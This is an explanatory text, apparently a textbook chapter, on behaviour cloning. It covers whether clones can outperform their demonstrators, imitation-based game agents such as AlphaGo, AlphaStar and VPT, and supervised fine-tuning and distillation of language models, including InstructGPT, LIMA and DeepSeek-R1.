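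A robot experiment in *CrowdMAPS* (2026) shows that random variation is a poor substitute for the variety in human choices. For each key moment, the data contained ten actions chosen by people, and the robot had carried out one of them. The experiment replaced the other nine with random variations on that one, matched to the typical spread among similar human choices. As the amount of this training data grew, success fell from 88% to 52% on an insertion task and from 60% to 24% on a sorting task. Random variation around one action can't represent a different way of doing the task. The experiment didn't measure whether a clone beat the best person.

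Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also ran an artificial test with controlled errors. Five labellers, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule, sorted random data into ten classes. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. In another test, language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. This result supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors, but the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

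### Demonstrators who stick to what they know

Proposition 1 assumes that everyone contributes equally in every situation, but lawyers write more about law than doctors do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates three ways of outperforming the sources: cancelling their errors, relying on whoever knows the topic, and combining what different sources know.

Relying on the right people can work even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer answers legal questions correctly 90% of the time and medical ones 30% of the time, and a doctor does the reverse. Each averages 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the clone is right on

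0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

of the questions. If they contributed equally to both subjects, it would score 60%, as Proposition 1 requires.

For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a clone sampled at temperature 1 can outperform both only if

E[(rₐ(s) − r_b(s)) (gₐ(s) − g_b(s))] > 0,

where rₐ(s) is the expected reward of demonstrator a in situation s and gₐ(s) is the share of the data on s that comes from a. In words, people must tend to contribute more where they are better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were right on 85% of medical questions, the condition would still hold, but the clone would score 83.5% and the lawyer 87.5%.

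The researchers tested these ideas on invented facts, so that a language model couldn't already know the answers. They took a network of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones and created simulated sources, each assigned some true claims and some false ones. Each source's claims were written as sentences of the form "The {relation} of {head} is {tail}", where the relation might be a person's country or occupation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these sentences and had it complete the true ones.

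In the error-cancelling test, 100 sources were each correct on a random 20% of the facts. The model answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at temperature 1. On a typical question, about 20 sources gave the correct answer while the wrong answers were spread over many names, so the correct answer was usually the most common. Abreu and colleagues made the errors independent by design, whereas a popular misconception would lead many sources to give the same wrong answer.

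For the test of expertise, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave the sources different levels of accuracy on each. A source that was right about a topic with probability s wrote down a fact from it with probability

αs + (1 − α).

A source never writes about a topic it doesn't know at α = 1, but at α = 0.8 it writes down 20% of the facts in such a topic and gets them wrong. With enough sources, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each source knew only 10% or 1% of the facts, and accuracy improved steadily as α rose from 0.8 to 1. Voting may also explain part of this result, because the researchers generated each source's false beliefs separately.

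When people don't stick to their own subjects, engineers can try to estimate who is reliable. *REALM* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on the assumption that annotator i gives the answer a with probability

wᵢ f*(a | s) + (1 − wᵢ) / m,

where f* is the best policy, m is the number of possible answers and wᵢ is the annotator's expertise. Training estimates both wᵢ and f* using only the record of who gave which answer. This is possible because people who are often right agree with one another more than people who guess. For the same reason, a group that shares a mistake could receive a high wᵢ.

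A clone can also differ from the average because its model is too simple to copy every error. Bain and Sammut's "clean-up effect" may be an example. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student's error is higher when it can represent the largest part of the teachers' error, and so copies it.

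### Answers that no demonstrator could give

Unlike the cases so far, the third way in the taxonomy doesn't require any demonstrator to have given the right answer. Suppose one demonstrator knows that Mira was born in Varnia, and another knows that the capital of Varnia is Oss. Neither can name the capital of Mira's birth country, but a model trained on data from both might be able to.

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can combine knowledge from different sources, using Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters. Each simulated source knew one topic. The training data contained the single facts and 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one source's knowledge, while the test questions required facts from two sources. The model scored 34%, even though it knew almost all the single facts. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type,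 scored 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but those examples were limited to what individual sources could work out for themselves.

Varied rephrasings of the single facts raised the score to 37%, but rephrasing the two-step examples had no effect. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%. Once the model has written "Varnia", some source could have answered the remaining question, so the problem reduces to relying on whoever knows the topic.

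This is the clearest case of a clone outperforming its demonstrators, because none of them could have given the correct answer. It is also the least reliable of the three effects, and it comes from how the network generalises, which the log loss doesn't determine.

### What remains of the ceiling

The argument that a clone can't outperform its demonstrators is most persuasive for actions the demonstrators never take. In a situation that appears in the data, an exact clone gives zero probability to any action that no demonstrator takes there, so it has every blind spot that all the demonstrators share. Changing the sampling temperature or adding more data from the same people doesn't fix this.

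A low temperature may remove strengths that only the best demonstrators have. Suppose 5% of players find a winning sacrifice, 70% play the same safe move and the rest play other moves. The clone plays the sacrifice 5% of the time at temperature 1, but almost never at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature removes rare brilliant moves along with rare blunders, which limits the clone most when the demonstrators differ more in insight than in carefulness.

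Still, a clone that only makes moves people make can play far better than people over a long task. If every demonstrator finds the right move 90% of the time and their errors are scattered, each of them plays 40 correct moves in a row about once in 68 attempts. The low-temperature clone does so every time. It may produce a complete sequence that no demonstrator ever has, even though each step is ordinary.

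The experiments therefore support transcendence through greater consistency and broader knowledge, but not through new ideas. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" out of their taxonomy. ChessFormer 1000 improved by about 500 points but still played at a level many people reach. The chess programs that far exceed the best humans rely on search or self-play, which can reveal the value of moves that no demonstrator would have chosen.

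## Clones in game-playing systems

Maia is meant to play like a person of a given strength, mistakes included. Developers who want a program to win can instead use a clone as a competent starting point for reinforcement learning, or to suggest moves for a search to examine. Where neither reinforcement learning nor search is practical, the clone can be the finished player. How much a clone contributes depends largely on how easily a program can practise the game and whether the game has a clear score.

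### AlphaGo's candidate moves

A Go position typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, presented in 2016, used a clone to choose which ones to examine. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. In test positions, its top-ranked move matched the expert's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group.

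The researchers then made a copy of the clone and improved it with reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training changed its parameters θ in the direction

z · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

for every move a that it had played, where z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. If z were always +1 and the moves came from human games, this would be the cloning update. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original clone. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, whereas the best earlier clone had won 11%.

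AlphaGo itself did search. To decide which continuation to explore next, it took the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of the continuations explored so far, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, P is the probability a policy network gives it, and c is the same for every move in the position. Suppose two moves have the same Q, but P is 40% for the first and 4% for the second. The search then tries the first move nine times before the second scores equally. If the probabilities are 98% and 0.1%, it takes 979 tries.

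AlphaGo played better when P came from the original clone than when it came from the stronger network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The formula makes this plausible, since the search is less likely to explore other moves when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one.

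The improved copy was more useful for judging positions. When the researchers trained a network to predict the winner from human games, it memorised the results, because all the positions in a game share one result. So they had the improved copy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. AlphaGo used a network trained on these positions when it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil.

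### Go without human games

A year later, DeepMind dropped the human data. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. It ran a search before every move, and training adjusted its network to predict both the search's choice and the eventual winner. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss was

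(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a),

where v is the network's predicted result, p(a) is its probability for move a, and π(a) is the probability that the search gave that move. The sum is the log loss of behaviour cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. A search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so copying it improves the network, and the better network then improves the next search. AlphaGo Zero did without human demonstrators but kept the cloning objective.

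After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but also human data and hand-designed inputs.

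In Go, human games gave a head start but weren't needed to reach the final strength. Search was still essential. The larger network scored 5,185 on the researchers' rating scale with search and 3,055 when it just played its most likely move, so on its own it remained weaker than the search it was trained to imitate.

### StarCraft II and the problem of exploration

Self-play suits Go because a computer can simulate the game exactly and the rules decide every winner. StarCraft II, in which players build an economy and an army in real time, also has a clear winner, but good strategies are much harder to find by trial and error. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that their program, AlphaStar, had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In their example, a program that has learned to fight with ground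 units loses more often when it first tries aircraft, so training steers it away from aircraft before it can learn to use them well.

The researchers first trained clones on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained them further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The clones, one for each of the game's three races, had an average rating of 3,699 in online matches, above 84% of ranked players. That is a strong result for cloning alone, but it is about 2,500 points below the cutoff for the second set of games.

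Reinforcement learning then raised the ratings to between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of players. During this stage, the agents were penalised in proportion to the KL divergence between their action probabilities and the clone's. Some also earned extra reward for following the order in which a particular human player had constructed buildings and units. A smaller experiment, which used a different rating scale, compared these uses of human data.

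| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the clone | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Further training that only started from the clone did little better than cloning alone. Most of the gain came from keeping the agent close to the clone throughout training, which preserved a range of human strategies. The experiment used one map, one pairing of races and limited training, so it doesn't rule out success through self-play alone.

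### Games that are hard to practise

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of games. If a commercial game runs only at normal speed and a match takes ten minutes, one computer would need 93 years to play 4.9 million matches, the number AlphaGo Zero played in its first training run. Someone must also write a program that scores the agent's play, and *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is hard to do across many commercial games.

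Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build whatever they like, has no natural score and gives a beginner very little to learn from. To collect one log from a tree, a player must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that attacks at each step with probability one half would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

### Inferring actions from Minecraft videos

The web has plenty of Minecraft videos, but most don't show which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used a separate network to recover the missing actions. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged the keyboard and mouse, then trained the network to infer each action from the frames before and after it.

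Inferring actions from video is much easier than cloning. A clone has to predict what the player will do next, which depends on the player's plans, whereas the action-inferring network is also given the frames that follow each action. If the view rises in the next few frames, the player probably pressed jump. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and needed roughly a hundredth of the data a clone would have needed. Later tests suggested that even 100 hours of logged play would have been enough.

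The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a clone with 500 million parameters on the labelled video. In an hour of play, or 72,000 actions, the clone could fell trees, make planks and occasionally build a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It built 0.19 tables an hour, while the paid players built 5.44. Some of this gap may reflect different aims rather than less ability, because the clone had learned from people doing all sorts of things. Further cloning on recordings of people building a simple house increased its crafting 59-fold, and it began to make wooden and stone tools.

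Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item needed along the way. An agent that started from random parameters never learned to collect logs reliably. The table compares the best agent, which started from a clone given extra training on early-game videos, with people who had the same goal.

| Item | Agent | People |
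|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

As in AlphaStar, the agent lost reward for behaving differently from the clone. Without this penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 of the 1.3 million games. The researchers think that while the agent was learning to chop wood, it forgot later skills, such as making a pickaxe, before it could earn a reward for them.

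### One clone for many games

A network that infers actions from video has to learn how a particular game responds to the controls. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) labelled videos of many games at once by using the small picture of a controller that some players add to their videos, with the pressed buttons lit up. They trained a network to read these pictures, which it did with 96% accuracy for buttons and somewhat less precision for joysticks. They collected 71,000 hours of video and kept the 40,000 in which the players were active at least half the time, because a clone trained on everything did nothing too often. They also hid the controller picture from the clone, which could otherwise have read the correct actions from it.

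The resulting dataset covers more than 1,000 games. NitroGen, a clone with about 500 million parameters, takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. The researchers tested it on 30 tasks in ten games, with five attempts at each, and it completed some tasks in games of very different styles. They also left one game out of training, then trained the clone further on a limited amount of play from that game. With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D role-playing game, it completed 52% more combat tasks than a model trained from scratch on the same recordings, but only 5% more of the tasks specific to that game.

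These percentages are relative to another model, and the evaluation has no human baseline, so it doesn't measure how NitroGen compares with human players. NitroGen also can't follow instructions or plan ahead, and it needed the game to pause while it computed each set of actions.

*Game-TARS*, from ByteDance, follows instructions. It starts from a model trained on images and text, and learns from over 500 billion tokens, including more than 20,000 hours of play. Some players described their thinking aloud as they played, and the model learned to write a short thought before acting at important moments. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that over 90% of recorded actions repeated the previous one, so a clone could achieve a low loss by always repeating the last action. The researchers halved the weight of an action in the loss each time it was repeated. This reduced accuracy on recorded play from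 59% to 47%, but accuracy at moments when the action changed rose from 12% to 39%. Success in Minecraft combat rose from 15% to 22%.

The full model succeeded in 72% of Minecraft tasks that involved exploring and handling objects, 55% of those that used menus and 66% of those that involved combat. The best earlier agents had managed 42%, 37% and 32%. The researchers also compared the model with people in four browser games that were new to both. In two of the games, the model's best score from at least five runs beat the best score among at least four people. This is a modest result, since the people were beginners, some of the tests lasted only 20 seconds, and the games paused while the model was computing.

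### More data and larger models

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, studied how clones improve with scale. Their demonstrators were programs, which could supply almost unlimited data. They trained clones of different sizes on eight Atari games and on NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, and found the best model size for each amount of computation C. In NetHack, the model size that gave the lowest loss grew in proportion to C^0.61, and the amount of data in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about four times as large and trained on about two and a half times as much data. As C increased, the loss fell smoothly and the game score rose.

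Clones reached the demonstrator's score in seven of the eight Atari games, and the researchers don't expect them to exceed it, as the ceiling theorem would suggest for a single demonstrator. In NetHack, the demonstrator was a hand-written program that averaged about 17,000 points. The best clone scored 7,784, compared with 4,504 for the previous best clone, but the fitted curve levels off below the demonstrator's score. One likely reason is that the program keeps track of events from thousands of steps earlier. Human players average about 127,000, so even a perfect clone of this program would score far below them.

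More data also helps when the demonstrators are people. Baker and colleagues' clones built crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video, and made stone tools only after training on all 70,000 hours and then on the house-building recordings. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised Game-TARS's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and records of other computer tasks raised it to 72%.

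A lower loss doesn't always mean better play, though. Tuyls and colleagues found that the two were closely related, but each of their clones copied one program in a game where points come often. Baker and colleagues found no consistent relationship, and in *Game-TARS* the version with lower accuracy played better. Human recordings contain long stretches of routine actions, which dominate the average loss, while a few well-timed actions may decide the game.

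### Game agents of 2026

Compounding error remains a problem for clones trained only on recordings. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, trained a small clone on 475 hours of people playing the shooting game Quake. In 40 two-minute attempts at the first level, the clone always got through the opening rooms but never finished, and it died in 33 of the attempts. NitroGen and Pixels2Play, another clone trained on many games, also failed to finish in five attempts each, and did not get as far. The comparison is rather unfair to NitroGen, because Malyshau had to improvise a translation from controller to keyboard that left out the jump button. The way his own clone failed suggests distribution shift, and he proposes adding examples of recovery to the training data.

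Two projects from late 2026 let the clone practise. In one, Ouyang and colleagues trained Player-1 on 16.4 hours of human play, then used reinforcement learning in 16 small games they had written to run quickly and be scored automatically. They tested it on 300 tasks in Minecraft, which was not one of the practice games.

In *Apprentice*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote an expert program for each of nine browser games. These programs read object positions directly from the game, while the clone sees only the screen. After ordinary cloning, the clone plays and the expert program labels the situations the clone reaches, as in DAgger. Reinforcement learning also rewards the clone for choosing the expert's action. The table shows success rates at each stage.

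| Agent | Before training | After cloning | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player-1, 9 billion parameters | 9.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Player-1, 35 billion parameters | 7.8% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Apprentice, 4 billion parameters | 4.7% | 43.3% | 57.8% |

Player-1 improved mainly at the skills it had practised. Seven of the 16 games were about aiming or fighting, and the smaller model's success rate rose from 12.5% to 52.3% in Minecraft combat, but only from 6.6% to 10.4% in gathering materials. NitroGen scored zero on the same 300 tasks, as expected for a model that can't read instructions.

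Apprentice's gain came from situations that the expert programs rarely got into. In one game, the clone slid off a moving platform and did nothing as it fell onto spikes. After practice, it steered in mid-air to a safe ledge. The expert's labels and the rewards worked better together than separately. Success fell to 28.1% with the labels alone, below the level after cloning, and to 39.4% with the rewards alone. The final agent still fell well short of its demonstrators, which succeeded in 93% of their attempts.

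Some general-purpose models can now play games without special training. According to *PlayCraft* (2026), models such as GPT-6 can work out an unfamiliar game from a short instruction and the screen, and improve over repeated attempts. Zhou and colleagues didn't test GPT-6, but the best of the four large open-weight models they tried succeeded in only 18.1% of attempts. In two games that depend on precise timing, none of the four succeeded in more than 5% of attempts, even though the games paused while they computed. Apprentice, a far smaller model, succeeded in 90% of attempts at one of these games and 82.5% at the other.

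## Supervised fine-tuning as the cloning of written answers

Developers use behaviour cloning to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. A pretrained model may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to answer instead, using example answers from people or other models.

### How the terms correspond

| Term | Driving | Supervised fine-tuning |
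|---|---|---|
| Situation | camera picture and speed | the prompt and the answer so far |
| Action | steering and pedal use | the next token |
| Demonstrator | the driver | the writer of the answer |
| Trajectory | one drive | one complete answer |
| Horizon | decisions in the drive | tokens in the answer |

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, also use a coarser description, in which the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is a single action. Both descriptions lead to the same loss. The probability of an answer y with m tokens, given the prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

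π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_m | x, y₁, …, y_{m−1}),

and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

Suppose the prompt is "Is Pluto a planet?" and the writer answered "No." The answer has three tokens: the word, the full stop and a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the log loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. This equals −log 0.1, because the model gave the whole answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. More than half of the loss comes from the end marker, because the model gave a probability of 0.75 to tokens that would continue the answer. Training on many such examples teaches the model to give short answers to simple questions.

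In training, the model predicts each token from the writer's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this exposes fine-tuning to the same distribution shift as a driving policy trained by behaviour cloning.

### The procedure

Developers first gather prompts and an answer to each. They then put every example into a fixed conversation format, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins or ends. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) added a new token for the end of a turn instead of reusing the one that ends a document, because the old token might have acquired other meanings during pretraining.

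The loss usually covers only the answer. The model still reads the prompt, but its predictions of the prompt's tokens don't count, because otherwise it would also learn to write like the people asking the questions. The same masking keeps faulty steps out of the loss. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), which fine-tunes small models on a stronger model's reasoning, computes the loss only on that reasoning and the final answer. When a model uses tools, the text a tool returns should also stay out of the loss, since the demonstrator didn't write it. Masking mistakes are easy to miss, and Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, has a chapter on a masking bug that ruins fine-tuning without any visible sign.

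Finally, the developers train the model on the examples, often in several passes. It is hard to know when to stop. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained for 16 passes. The log loss on examples kept out of training began to rise after the first pass, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving. Zhou and colleagues saw the same conflict, so they picked a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its answers instead of using the log loss.

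A likely reason is that repeated training makes the model overconfident about wording. Like the overconfident chess clone, it can give too little probability to the words a new writer chose and still produce a good answer.

### Where the comparison with driving is loose

When a language model chooses a token, software adds it to the text. The model therefore has no physics to learn, and its input includes everything it has written so far. In driving, by contrast, the camera picture that follows a turn of the wheel depends on the road, the tyres and other traffic. A language model's next input also depends on something outside the model when a user replies or the model uses a tool.

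Unlike a driving log, a finished answer also does not record the demonstrator's actions in the order she took them. She may have started with the conclusion, deleted a paragraph and looked up a date. The clone has to produce the revised text in a single pass, from left to right.

### WebGPT

OpenAI's WebGPT resembles driving more than most language-model tasks do, because its actions had effects beyond adding text. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) call their first training stage "behavior cloning (i.e., supervised fine-tuning)". They connected GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to a text-only web browser and had it answer questions that needed answers of a paragraph or more. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a short summary of what it had done. It replied with a command, such as to search, click a link or save a quotation.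 When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer based on the quotations.

GPT-3 couldn't use the browser without training because it didn't know which commands were valid. The researchers therefore paid people to answer questions in a graphical version of the same browser and collected about 6,000 demonstrations. The people's commands served as the labels.

The researchers also collected about 21,500 judgments of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a reward model, a network that predicts such judgments. When the clone wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one, people preferred the result to the clone's ordinary answers 68% of the time and to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. If preferences combine as chess ratings do, the clone's ordinary answers would have beaten the demonstrators' only about 37% of the time. The system therefore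 seems to have passed its demonstrators because of the selection rather than the cloning. Nakano and colleagues didn't expect imitation alone to win more than half of the comparisons, though they thought it possible if the clone was less erratic than the people it copied.

Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped less, and people preferred its answers to the clone's 58% of the time. The gap looked larger at first, but much of it disappeared once the researchers had carefully tuned the clone's number of training passes and sampling temperature. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make imitation look worse than it is.

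Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward model's score by only about 0.13, which corresponds to people preferring the new answers 53% of the time.

Newer models need human browsing records for a different reason. According to *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026), they can already click and type, but they waste effort on unfamiliar websites because they lack information about where to start and when to stop, which those records provide.

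### InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a set of models fine-tuned to handle ordinary requests. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and gave them written instructions. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the models, and the contractors made up the rest. When a request was vague, the contractors had to work out what the customer probably wanted.

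Raters preferred the resulting clone to GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples of following instructions. But they preferred a version trained further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model as in WebGPT, to the clone. This later training penalised the model for behaving differently from the clone, as AlphaStar's training did.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than the clone of the contractors, which had learned from about one-seventieth as many prompts. The public collections were mostly tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short factual questions. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while 57% were for open-ended writing or ideas. As with other clones, having demonstrations of the right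 situations mattered more than having many of them.

A model trained this way resembles a particular group of people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits the model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general. Even after screening and training, the contractors agreed about which answer was better only 73% of the time, so the model had no single standard to learn.

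### LIMA and the thousand examples

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested how few demonstrations would be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from the websites Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, the researchers kept only highly rated answers of medium length and dropped any written in the first person.

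People compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time, and that of GPT-4 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples that another language model had generated.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They propose that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. In cloning terms, a pretrained model imitates a mixture of many writers, some of whom answer questions carefully while others joke or change the subject. Fine-tuning makes it imitate the careful ones nearly all the time.

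The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversations. Each of the 1,000 training examples had only one exchange, and in ten test conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 longer dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on one of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it must have learned most of that already.

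In tests on a smaller model, better and more varied examples improved the answers, but sixteen times as many examples of the same kind did not. However, ChatGPT graded these answers for helpfulness, and it can miss factual errors. LIMA was also less reliable than commercial products. Its training data included only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent.

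### Stronger models as demonstrators

Writing good answers is slow, which Zhou and colleagues give as the main limitation of their approach. Many developers instead collected answers from a stronger model. This is distillation, but when another company owns the stronger model, the developers usually see only its text and not the probabilities it assigned to possible tokens.

Early results looked excellent, and some people concluded that anyone could cheaply reproduce the best commercial models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens from ChatGPT conversations. Raters judged about 70% of the best clone's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

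Tests of knowledge gave a different picture. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 17% | 20% |
| Also fine-tuned on general ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Also fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

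ChatGPT itself scored 31%. General imitation made the models less accurate, perhaps partly because they had learned to chat and the test required answers of only a few words. It did not improve their coding or problem-solving either. Narrow imitation worked much better, with only about 6,000 examples.

However, the clones had copied ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the clone 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also contained a list about 83% of the time, which is the most one could expect from a clone. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The clones also picked up ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

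Style is easier to copy because it appears in every answer, while any one fact may appear in a single conversation or none. The raters were mostly not experts, and a confident, well-organised answer could persuade them even when it was wrong. LIMA's results rest on similar ratings, which is a reason to be careful with them too. But Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved the clone much more than additional ChatGPT answers did, and they agree with Zhou and colleagues that abilities come mainly from pretraining.

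### Copying the working as well as the answer

Distillation became much more successful once the demonstrations included reasoning traces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. It also released smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that the fine-tuned models did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

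*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with public data. Its final model, OpenThinker3, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.2 million examples. It averaged 55.3% over twelve tests of mathematics, programming and science, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's clone of the same size and 24.0% for the one model in the comparison that had no special training in reasoning. These tests have definite right answers, so a confident style can't explain the gain.

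Several things had changed since 2023, and no experiment separates them completely:

- A trace contains the intermediate steps, so the clone can learn a way of working and not just what a conclusion looks like. Part of the revision that a finished answer hides is now on the page.
- The demonstrations concentrated on a few subjects. This fits the finding of Gudibande and colleagues that narrow imitation works.
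- There was far more text. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 29 times as many as the largest set of ChatGPT conversations in the 2023 study.
- The base models were better, so there was more for fine-tuning to bring out.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests specialist knowledge, OpenThinker3 scored 10.2%, no better than the 12.7% scored by the model without reasoning training. Learning to reason may not help much when a model lacks the necessary facts, although such low scores are weak evidence for this.

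The amount of data mattered more for reasoning than it had for style. An early model in the project's series learned from 17,000 examples and solved 14.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Later versions, trained on 114,000, one million and 1.2 million examples, solved 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0%. The quality of the data also improved, so quantity does not explain the whole rise.

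Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples, to find out which choices mattered. Taking several answers to each question from the demonstrator helped, and could enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture from many. No method of removing bad answers made a significant difference. QwQ-32B was the best demonstrator even though it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the tests, so a model's own score is not a reliable guide to how well other models will learn from it.

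### Fine-tuning in a full training pipeline

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned R1 itself. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any demonstrations. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing.

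For R1, the developers therefore alternated between the two methods. They first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers. They then did a much larger round of fine-tuning, followed by more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The table shows the data for the larger round of fine-tuning.

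| Subject | Examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The general examples make up 22% of the total but only about 6% of the tokens. If every token counts equally in the loss, mathematics and programming dominate this stage even more than they do by number of examples.

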